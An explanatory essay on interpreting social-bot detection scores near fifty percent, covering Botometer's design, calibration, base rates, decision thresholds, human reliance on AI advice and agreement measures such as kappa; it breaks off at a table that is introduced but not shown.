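# How people respond to automated detection scores near fifty percent

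## Bot scores and what a value near fifty percent means

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. Some are harmless, such as a Twitter account that posted every hour in imitation of Big Ben. Others pass for people, and their operators use them to inflate follower counts, promote stocks and cryptocurrencies, or make a political opinion look more popular than it is. These accounts are often hard to distinguish from people by eye, so researchers have built detectors, programs that examine an account's public activity and return a bot score, a number for how bot-like the account looks. Depending on the tool, the score runs from 0 to 1, from 0 to 5, or from 0 to 100 percent.

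A bot score near either end of the scale is easy to act on, but one near the middle (a midrange score) favours neither answer, and whoever asked for it still has to decide how to treat the account. Whether people make that decision well depends on what the score means, which is less obvious than it looks.

### From an account to a score

The best-known bot detector is Botometer, which the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University launched in 2014. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes its fourth version. When someone submits an account, Botometer fetches the account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention it, and computes over 1,000 numerical features from them. These cover the user profile, the account's friends, its network, and the timing, content, language and sentiment of its posts. Examples include the length of the screen name and the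 number of verbs in the tweets.

The list then goes into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about a few features (does the account have more than so many followers? is it older than so many days?) that ends in "bot" or "human". The training procedure derives the questions from thousands of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Engineers call each tree's answer a vote, and the score is the share of trees that vote "bot" (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). If 52 of 100 trees vote "bot", the football account scores 0.52.

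The fourth version has several forests instead of one. According to the developers' announcement, CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), human accounts resemble one another while bots come in many types. The tool therefore has specialised classifiers for types such as fake followers, spammers and financial bots, and combines their outputs according to each classifier's confidence. Scores from this design tend to cluster near the two ends of the scale, which should make midrange scores rarer than with a single forest.

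Botometer needed a constant supply of new tweets, and Twitter ended free access to them in 2023. The new price was up to $42,000 a month, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. Public use of the tool fell from about 520 checks a day in June 2023 to none by early July, according to the query logs analysed in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026). The service came back in 2024 as Botometer X, which is mostly an archive. According to the notes for *botometer*, the official Python package, it returns scores computed in advance from data collected before June 2023, using a lighter model called BotometerLite that uses only profile information. In the notes' example, the observatory's account has a score of 0.21, time-stamped 25 May 2023. Users who have their own data can also get new scores, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. So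 anyone who looks up an account today may well be reading a score that is more than three years old.

A bot score describes an account at the time of the check, and an old score may be out of date because scores drift even when the tool stays the same. Yang and colleagues plotted the score of one account that posted about 16 tweets a week, and it rose and fell throughout the period from September 2020 to November 2021.

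### Why 0.52 is not a 52 percent chance

The forest's raw score ranks accounts, so an account at 0.7 is more bot-like than one at 0.3. Counting votes does not guarantee that 70 percent of the accounts at 0.7 are bots. A raw score of 0.52 is easy to misread as a 52 percent chance that the account is a bot, or as a sign that the account is 52 percent automated.

Calibration adds this guarantee by matching scores to frequencies, so that half of all accounts scored 0.5 are bots. To check whether a detector is calibrated, researchers sort labelled accounts into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual share of bots. Yang and colleagues did this with 20 bins in their 2019 paper, then corrected the scores by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) from raw scores to observed labels. The correction changes the accounts' scores but not their order,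 so the detector ranks bots above humans exactly as well as before.

The check showed that most raw scores fell in a fairly narrow band around the middle, and that the share of bots climbed steeply within that band. A small difference in raw score there could therefore reflect a large difference in evidence. Users who saw one raw score at a time could not know this, and the developers concluded that the display misled them into seeing uncertainty about most accounts. Some scores near 0.5 were a product of the scale. From 2018 the website showed calibrated scores on a scale from 0 to 5, so that people would stop reading them as probabilities.

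### How uncertain is fifty percent?

Once a number really is a probability, information theory gives a measure of how much doubt it leaves. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, each term contributes half a bit, so the total entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. It falls to about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1. The curve is quite flat near the top, so the entropy at p = 0.6 is still 0.97 bits. A probability of 60 percent is therefore almost as uninformative as an even chance, which is a reason to discuss scores near fifty percent and not only the exact midpoint.

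Even a calibrated score gives the probability that an account is a bot only if the account comes from a population with the same share of bots, called the base rate, as the calibration data. Botometer's developers describe their training data as roughly half bots and half humans, but they cite a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an account is a bot after seeing its score equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of how often bots get that score to how often humans do. If the score was calibrated on an even mix of bots and humans, both groups get a value of 0.5 equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For an account drawn at random from a population with 15 percent bots, the probability that it is a bot is therefore 15 percent both before and after a score of 0.5.

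The table works this through for a score calibrated on an exactly even mix.

| Calibrated score | Chance of a bot, base rate 50% | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a bot, base rate 15% | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.47 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.88 | 29% | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0.61 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.29 | 77% | 0.78 |

With a base rate of 15 percent, uncertainty is greatest at a score of 0.85, and at a score of 0.5, "human" is the much better guess. But people usually check accounts they already find suspicious. Bots may be a good deal more common among those accounts, and people can't work out the right base rate from the score. Yang and colleagues also noted in 2019 that a sample of suspicious accounts calls for a higher starting probability.

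Botometer tried to account for how common bots are with a second number, the Complete Automation Probability, which assumes that 15 percent of accounts are automated. In the fourth version this number became cumulative, giving the probability that an account with a given score *or a higher one* is automated. This helps researchers estimate how many mistakes a cut-off will produce. It is less useful for judging a single midrange account, because the figure for 0.5 also includes accounts scoring 0.8 and 0.95, and will usually be too high for that account.

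### Where to draw the line

Labeling accounts as bots or humans requires a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. On a well-calibrated scale, the natural choice is 0.5 if the base rate matches and mistaking a human for a bot is as bad as missing a bot. The 2022 tutorial calls 0.5 the most common choice in the literature and also mentions 0.7 and 0.8. Elmas notes that Botometer has no official threshold and treats scores below 0.2 and above 0.8 as confident. The best threshold can also be below 0.5, as in Pew Research Center's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5*. In one sample of 206 accounts coded by a third party, accuracy peaked near 0.43.

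The labels of midrange accounts depend on the choice of threshold, so these accounts can reverse a result. In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's stock, and asked which topic had the most bot activity. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets. With 0.7, they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, so raising the threshold changed those accounts' labels from bot to human, whereas more of the Apple scores were close to 1. The samples were small and meant only as a demonstration, but the scores were identical in both analyses.

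### How an account ends up in the middle

A score near fifty percent sometimes reflects a lack of data. Botometer performs poorly on inactive accounts because a handful of tweets gives its timing and language features almost nothing to measure. The trees still vote, and a split vote is likely. This is the only kind of midrange score that might become clearer with time, provided the account keeps posting and the detector can still fetch the posts.

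An account can also supply plenty of data that conflicts. In the tutorial's example, an operator writes posts much as an ordinary user would but controls many accounts with a script. Trees that use content features tend to classify the account as human, trees that use timing or network features tend to classify it as a bot, and the score comes out around 0.5. Botometer's language and sentiment features assume English, so for a Turkish or Japanese account they are meaningless and may distort the score by creating a false conflict. The tool offers a separate score that excludes them.

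Some accounts really are part human and part automated, and are sometimes called cyborgs. A person might schedule most posts through software and step in to answer replies. Whether such an account counts as a bot depends on the definition. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines any partly automated account as a bot, but an annotator who only asks whether the account can hold a conversation would label it human. If both kinds of label get into the training data, the forest learns from contradictory examples, and its divided vote partly reflects disagreement among annotators. Collecting more tweets from the account will not resolve that disagreement. Cresci and colleagues would prefer labels that record degrees of automation. On such a scale 0.5 could mean "about half automated", which is not what it means on Botometer's scale.

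Finally, the account may be unlike any in the training data because it is a new kind of bot or belongs to a community the data left out. The trees then apply rules learned from other accounts. This may produce a score near 0.5, but it may equally produce a wrong score near 0 or 1, so a score far from 0.5 doesn't prove that the training data included similar accounts.

The score alone does not show which of these situations applies, because two accounts at 0.52 can have nothing in common except their vote count.

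### How far detectors carry over to new accounts

Unfamiliar accounts may be a common problem. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, a study from MIT, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the datasets of labelled Twitter accounts that researchers use to build and test detectors. The team was originally studying harmful information and needed to filter out bots. An off-the-shelf model sorted the team's first dataset with 99 percent accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," Schutzman told Walsh in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*.

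The way the datasets were collected made bots and humans artificially easy to tell apart. In one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes-or-no question separated them with 98 percent accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bots and on humans, for which guessing gives 0.5. The result was between 0.52 and 0.57 for six of the ten datasets and between 0.77 and 0.84 for three others. They attributed the higher results to datasets sharing accounts or using similar collection methods.

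These forests used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so the figures do not measure the performance of Botometer, which uses a thousand features. Cresci and colleagues, two of whom helped build Botometer, object on related grounds that the MIT team drew conclusions about the whole field from a narrow set of methods. They also argue that datasets will always have quirks, because bots come in networks that one operator created for one purpose. Their objection to the breadth of the claim is fair, but the weakness itself is little disputed. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and they cite earlier studies that found the same weakness. Botometer's developers had reported in 2019 that accuracy was generally lower on datasets they had kept out of training, and that their models carried over better to new humans than to new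 bots.

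## What a careful judge should do with a fifty percent score

People who look up a bot score have usually already seen the account and formed an impression of it. To label the account, they have to combine that impression with the score and the base rate, then weigh the two possible mistakes, calling a person a bot and calling a bot a person. Both steps have standard solutions, and applying them often leaves the label the same as it was before the score appeared.

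### Combining an impression with a score

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a base rate of 15 percent gives odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Every piece of evidence, an impression as much as a score, has a likelihood ratio (how often bots produce it divided by how often humans do), and the judge multiplies:

odds of a bot = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the impression × likelihood ratio of the score

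Suppose an account looks like a bot to the judge, as do 60 percent of bots and 40 percent of humans. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is weak evidence. The odds that the account is a bot rise from 0.18 to 0.26, a probability of 21 percent. Counting accounts gives the same answer. Among 1,000 accounts, 90 of the 150 bots and 340 of the 850 humans look like bots to the judge, and 90 out of 430 is 21 percent.

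Now the detector returns 50 percent. If its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of bots and humans, this score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 21 percent.

A fifty percent score is strong evidence that an account is a bot if the developers calibrated the score on a population with 15 percent bots. Half of the accounts with this score in that population are bots, so a bot must be about 5.7 times as likely as a human to get it (0.85/0.15). Multiplying the judge's prior odds of 0.26 by 5.7 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60 percent.

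So a displayed score of "50 percent" can lead the judge to a probability of 21 percent or 60 percent. Botometer's 2018 version gave both a bot score, which doesn't account for how rare bots are, and a Complete Automation Probability, which does. Someone who reads the bot score as a probability will overestimate the chance that an account is a bot, and someone who applies the 15 percent base rate again to the Complete Automation Probability will underestimate it.

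Often the judge can't know which kind of number is on the screen, and then there is no single correct Bayesian answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), makes this point about advice from any source whose workings people don't know. In its experiment, 377 Americans estimated from photographs whether people were over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimates. Participants revised less when their first estimate was near the middle than when the AI contradicted a confident estimate. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio predicts roughly the reverse, since it moves middling probabilities the most. But participants who didn't know how the AI produced its verdicts had no fixed ratio to apply, so it is hard to call this pattern a mistake.

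If the judge of the suspicious account still thinks the two kinds of calibration are equally likely after seeing the score, the judge can at least average the probability of a bot under each, which gives about 40 percent.

### When the impression and the score share evidence

The multiplication assumes that the judge's impression and the detector's score are independent once we know whether the account is a bot. Among bots, accounts that look suspicious to the judge must score no higher than the rest, and the same must hold among humans. This will often be false, because the judge and the detector use the same public profile.

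Suppose the judge is suspicious only because the account posts 200 times a day, and the detector already uses posting rate. An account that posts this much and still scores only 50 percent probably has other features that point towards a human. Once the judge knows the score, the impression adds no information, so its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1. The correct probability is then 15 percent rather than 21 with the first detector, and 50 percent rather than 60 with the second. With the first detector, the judge should become less suspicious after seeing a score of 50 percent.

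A judge may give full weight to an impression that rests on something the detector can't measure, such as a joke that only locals would get. In general, the right weight depends on how often bots give that impression compared with humans *that have the same score*. Few people could estimate that ratio, but a judge can ask whether their suspicion comes from something the detector has already counted.

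There is evidence that even experts do not make this correction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various conditions. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the image.

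Of these two errors, only ignoring the overlap can explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues show that it can leave someone worse off than without the AI, while someone who only gives the AI too little weight still benefits from it. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows how the value of an AI's advice depends on the share of its information that is redundant given what the person already knows. When the share is low, the AI helps even people who ignore the overlap. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When the share is high, showing them the AI's output is never the best option. The person should decide alone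 if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong enough. A perfect Bayesian never loses by seeing an informative signal, but declining to look at the score can be sensible for everyone else.

### The costs of a false accusation and a missed bot

A probability does not settle the label, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let C_FP be the cost of calling a human a bot (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of calling a bot human (a false negative). If the account is a bot with probability p, the answer "bot" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and the answer "human" has an expected cost of p × C_FN. "Bot" is the better answer when

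(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 if a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed bot. In the second case, at a probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 1.5 for the label "bot" and 0.5 for "human", so "human" is the right label even though the judge thinks a bot is just as likely.

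A judge who weighs errors this way should answer "bot" only when the odds are above 3. The base rate and the impression together give odds of 0.26, so the score would need a likelihood ratio of more than 11. That means a score of at least 0.92 on a scale calibrated to an even mix, or about 0.67 on a scale calibrated to the 15 percent base rate. A midrange score isn't enough on either scale.

The harm from a wrong label depends on what happens next. Quietly muting a real person does little damage, but getting them removed from a platform does a lot. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists such removals among the consequences of false positives. The harm also depends on who is asking. When Yang and colleagues surveyed visitors to Botometer's website in 2018, occasional users worried more about humans misclassified as bots, and frequent users worried more about missed bots. A typical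 occasional user might be checking their own account, while a frequent user might be an advertiser counting a celebrity's fake followers. These two people could reasonably choose different labels for the same score.

The threshold formula is a standard result. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states it as a theorem for calibrated models, assuming the base rate is the same in training and in use. If the base rate has changed, the judge has to correct the probability, as in the example above, before applying the threshold.

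They also point out that accuracy, the share of correct labels, treats both errors as equally serious. In their survey of 2024 papers from three machine learning conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. In a bot detection experiment, a participant who thinks an account is 60 percent likely to be a bot but answers "human", out of concern about false accusations, lowers their expected accuracy but may still be making the right decision.

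Developers could in principle build the costs into the detector by changing the proportion of negative examples (here, humans) in the training data, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem on how to do this. With costs of 3 and 1, the developers would triple the number of humans, and both answers would then be equally good at a score of 0.5. But the paper also argues that such rebalancing barely changes what some standard learning methods produce, which is a reason to leave the scores alone and move the threshold.

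### Thresholds from tolerated error rates

Few people can put a number on the harm of a false accusation. It may be easier to decide how many false accusations are tolerable and set the threshold accordingly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) do this for a related problem, detecting AI-written text. They ran three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four language models. They then set a "policy cap", a maximum share of human passages a detector may wrongly flag, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and compared how much AI text the detectors missed.

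The results depend heavily on the cap on the share of human passages a detector may wrongly flag. With a cap of 1 percent, the commercial detector GPTZero missed between 0.2 and 3 percent of AI passages, depending on which model had written them. With a cap of 0.5 percent, it missed all of them. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing. Another commercial detector, Pangram, met the 0.5 percent cap and still missed less than 0.5 percent of AI passages.

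A cap also avoids the problem that a score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors. With a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and the open-source detector flagged 95 percent of them. Jabarian and Imas also calculated, for each detector and type of text, the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI text caught and the share of human text wrongly flagged. For restaurant reviews it was 0.002 for Pangram and 0.95 for GPTZero, so a review that scored 0.5 would be far above Pangram's threshold and far below GPTZero's.

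These thresholds came from the same passages as the error rates, so they may work less well on new text. The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01 percent, because one wrongly flagged passage out of 1,992 is already 0.05 percent.

A cap on false positives limits the share of humans who are accused, but estimating the share of accusations that are false also requires the base rate. If a bot detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 1 percent of humans, about 6 percent of its accusations are false when 15 percent of accounts are bots. When only 1 percent of accounts are bots, more than half of its accusations are false.

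### When ignoring the score is rational

The table applies these rules to the suspicious account, where the judge's probability is 21 percent before seeing the score. It assumes that the impression and the score are independent.

| Cost of a false accusation : cost of a missed bot | Threshold | Label before the score (21%) | Label after 50%, calibrated on an even mix (21%) | Label after 50%, calibrated on 15% bots (60%) |
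|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | human | human | human |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | human | human | bot |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | human | human | bot |
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 | bot | bot | bot |

The score changes the label in only two of the eight cases. A score calibrated on an even mix of bots and humans carries no information about this account, so the judge can ignore it. In the top and bottom rows, a score calibrated on 15 percent bots does carry information, and the judge should raise or lower the probability to 60 percent, but the label stays the same. An observer who sees only labels could not tell this judge from one who never read the score, so the reluctance to answer "bot" that researchers have observed is not in itself an error.

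Ignoring the score is a mistake in the two remaining cases, where the evidence moves the probability past the judge's threshold. If both errors are equally bad, a judge who under-relies on the score and still answers "human" when the probability of a bot is 60 percent will mislabel 60 out of 100 such accounts instead of 40. A judge who considers a missed bot three times as bad as a false accusation can make the opposite mistake by reading an uninformative fifty percent as a real probability, raising the estimate from 21 to 50 percent, and calling the accounts bots.

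Research on human use of AI has often defined appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By this standard, a judge who follows good odds but is unlucky has relied on the AI inappropriately. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and also doesn't know the answer. They define reliance as the probability of going with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. A person under-relies if this probability is lower than the rational decision-maker's, and over-relies if it is higher.

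A person can also follow the detector exactly as often as they should, but on the wrong cases. Suppose a judge considers 100 accounts human and a detector labels them all as bots. The detector has an 80 percent chance of being right on 40 of them and a 40 percent chance on the other 60. Always following the detector gives 56 correct labels on average, and never following it gives 44. The higher number, 56, is the baseline. The rational decision-maker follows the detector only on the first 40 accounts and gets 68 right on average, which is the benchmark.

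A judge who follows the detector on 20 of those 40 accounts and on no others gets 56 right. This judge picks sensible cases but too few of them, and the shortfall of 12 is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. A judge who follows the detector on 40 of the 100 accounts at random has exactly the right level of reliance and gets about 49 right. The shortfall of 19 is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to see when the detector is the better guide. (The framework expresses both losses as multiples of the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12.)

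When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way, some of the conclusions changed. In one, on questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by adding human judgement.

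For midrange scores, it is particularly important to measure the loss from people's decisions, and not just how often they follow the AI. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the true probability is 52 percent, choosing the less likely label leads to only 4 extra errors per 100 accounts on average. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information, every level of reliance does equally well.

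### Why calibration may not be enough

Discrimination loss need not be the judge's own failing, even when the score is well calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a reasonable person follows a monotone rule, meaning that the person never switches from "bot" to "human" when either the AI's confidence or their own confidence that the account is a bot goes up and the other doesn't go down. They then show that in some situations every monotone rule falls short of the best possible decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide on average.

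The overlap between impression and score is again the cause. In this invented example, a detector returns only two scores, and accounts are split evenly among the four combinations of score and impression.

| | Share of bots if the account looks human | Share of bots if it looks like a bot | Share of bots overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Score 0.6 | 80% | 40% | 60% |

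The detector is perfectly calibrated, and accounts that look like bots are more often bots (55 percent against 45). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to call an account that looks like a bot a bot if it scores 0.4 but human if it scores 0.6. This policy labels 75 percent of accounts correctly. Hardly anyone would discover it, because it requires being less suspicious of a higher score. The best rule in which a higher score never lowers suspicion gets 70 percent right.

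As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property they call human-alignment, which means that the true share of bots never falls when the score, the judge's confidence or both go up. A monotone rule can then be optimal. One way to achieve human-alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the judge's confidence, so that the detector in the example would display 10, 70, 80 or 40 percent. This requires collecting the judge's confidence before showing a score, which public bot detectors don't do.

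Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea on 703 people with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the 21 cards they saw differed in how well they represented the pile, which changed how well the players' confidence lined up with the AI's. When players first picked the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

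Those groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment, so a fourth group gives a better test of alignment's effect. Its players saw cards chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence to fit players' own confidence. The adjustment reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the rate of good final guesses by about 2 percentage points. Alignment seems to matter, but the one correction a developer could apply produced a small gain.

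The most useful number may also depend on whether people will later have to judge without the detector. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised estimating probabilities alongside an AI that was about 94 percent accurate, which showed its predictions in one of three formats, then took a test without it. The paper concludes that the probabilities that best describe the model's accuracy are not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge alone.

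## How deference is measured when the score points neither way

Deference is a change in a person's judgement towards a machine's output, caused by seeing that output. When a detector labels an account "bot", researchers can measure deference by counting how many people who thought the account was human change their answer. A score of exactly fifty percent favours neither label, so neither answer shows that a person has followed or defied the detector.

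Guo and colleagues measure reliance only when the person and the AI disagree, so their measure can't be used for a score of fifty percent, which favors neither answer. Researchers can still test whether the score has an effect by comparing people who saw it with people who judged the same accounts without it.

### An experiment with four groups

A plain comparison between "score" and "no score" leaves several explanations open. A score on the screen might make people suspicious merely because somebody thought the account worth checking, or people might treat any number as a hint. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning participants at random to four groups, who all judge the same accounts with real scores near fifty percent:

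- The no-score group sees only the accounts.
- The midrange group also sees the score, such as "50%".
- The forced-label group sees the score with a verdict, such as "50%: bot".
- The uninformative group sees "50%" too, but the instructions explain that the display shows this number for every account.

If the uninformative group differs from the no-score group, the presence of a number has an effect. Any further difference between the midrange and uninformative groups comes from the belief that a detector has analysed the account. The forced-label group shows the effect of adding a verdict. Half of this group should see "bot" and the other half "human", because otherwise general suspicion could be mistaken for deference to the verdict. Neither verdict would deceive participants, since published thresholds for bots fall on both sides of 0.5.

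The uninformative group is included because people give some weight even to poor advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), students estimated flight distances between European cities and then saw another person's estimates. One adviser's estimates were off by 55 percent on average, compared with about 46 percent for the well-rested students' own first estimates. These students still moved 22 percent of the way towards the adviser's estimates. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two poor estimates can reduce the error.

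Earlier experiments contain parts of this design. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. One group had no help, and the others saw a language model's suggested tags as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a study of fake hotel reviews in which one group saw the AI's label with a random heatmap that looked like an explanation but contained no information.

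### Label rates and raw agreement

The simplest measure is the change in label rate:

change = share of "bot" answers with the score − share of "bot" answers without it

If 55 percent of answers are "bot" in the no-score group and 80 percent in the midrange group, the difference is 25 percentage points. But if the score makes people more suspicious of half the accounts and equally less suspicious of the rest, the overall difference is zero, so researchers should also compare the groups account by account.

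With a forced label, the same two rates give an estimate of how many people followed the verdict. If the verdict "bot" raises the share of people who answer "bot" from 55 to 80 percent, then of every 45 people who would have answered "human", 25 followed the verdict, or 56 percent. Berger and colleagues use this method for experiments that didn't ask for a first answer. They set the estimate to zero whenever people moved away from the AI's verdict. This can produce a positive average even when the verdict has no effect, because chance moves some rates toward the verdict and others away from it, and only the movements away are set to zero.

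Raw agreement is the share of pairs of judges who give an account the same label. If x of J judges answer "bot", it is

[x(x − 1) + (J − x)(J − x − 1)] / [J(J − 1)]

With 6 "bot" answers from 10 judges, 21 of the 45 pairs match, or 47 percent.

Agreement between judges can rise without anybody judging better. Suppose judges answer independently and every account, bot or human, has a 55 percent chance of getting the label "bot". Two judges then agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. If a display raises the chance to 80 percent for every account, agreement rises to 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. The judges still can't tell bots from humans, because both get the label equally often.

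| Label rate for every account | Raw agreement | Expected kappa | Accuracy if 50% are bots | Accuracy if 15% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0 | 50% | 46.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 50% | 29% |

If bots are rare, the judges agree more and are wrong more often.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The kappa column shows agreement after a correction for chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the general formula as

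κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. Cohen's kappa is for two judges. If their label rates are p₁ and p₂, then Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Fleiss' kappa is for two or more judges. It averages raw agreement over all accounts and uses the pooled label rate p, so Pe = p² + (1 − p)². In the example above, observed agreement equals chance agreement both before and after the change, so expected kappa stays at zero.

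The correction makes kappa sensitive to how evenly judges use the two labels. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all the dogs. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the agreed cases split evenly between "yes" and "no", the same 88 percent gave a kappa of 0.77. A bot score that changes how often judges use each label can therefore change kappa even if the judges agree just as often as before. Reporting agreement separately for each label helps to show this; in the real data, it was 94 percent for "yes" and 22 percent for "no".

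Kappa also depends on which accounts are in the sample. Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020), in *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, labelled 5,082 accounts on the programming site GitHub, with two raters per account. The raters agreed on about 97 percent of accounts, and kappa was 0.84. Most of these accounts were easy to classify. An experiment limited to midrange accounts leaves out the easy ones, so a much lower kappa wouldn't show that its judges were careless.

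A high kappa doesn't prove that judges are accurate either. Suppose a detector randomly marks half the accounts "bot" and the rest "human", and every judge sees the same verdicts. If the judges call 80 percent of the accounts marked "bot" bots, and 20 percent of the others, raw agreement is 0.68 and chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.36. Yet if half the accounts are bots, the judges are right only half the time. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions inflate measures of reliability in this way. In their experiment, all five annotators chose 8 percent of the model's suggested tags when they worked without help, compared with 38 percent when the tags were already highlighted.

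Labels made with AI help can also distort measures of accuracy. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false tags, was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. An experiment on bot scores should therefore take its correct answers from a source that the scores haven't influenced.

### Separating skill from willingness to answer "bot"

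Signal detection theory uses two numbers to describe a judge, one for skill and one for caution. It assumes that each account gives the judge an impression, and that the judge answers "bot" when the impression is stronger than a cut-off. The strength of the impressions follows one normal curve for humans and another, centered further up the scale, for bots. In the usual version, both curves have the same spread.

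Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. The judge requires more evidence before answering "bot" when c is positive and less when it is negative.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of bots that the judge calls bots) and the false alarm rate F (the share of humans that the judge calls bots):

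d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false alarm rate of 0.30 has a z(H) of 0.13 and a z(F) of −0.52, so d′ is about 0.65 and c is about 0.20. This judge has some skill and is slightly reluctant to answer "bot", which may be reasonable if false accusations are harmful or bots are rare.

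The table shows two ways in which such a judge might respond to a score, in a sample that is half bots.

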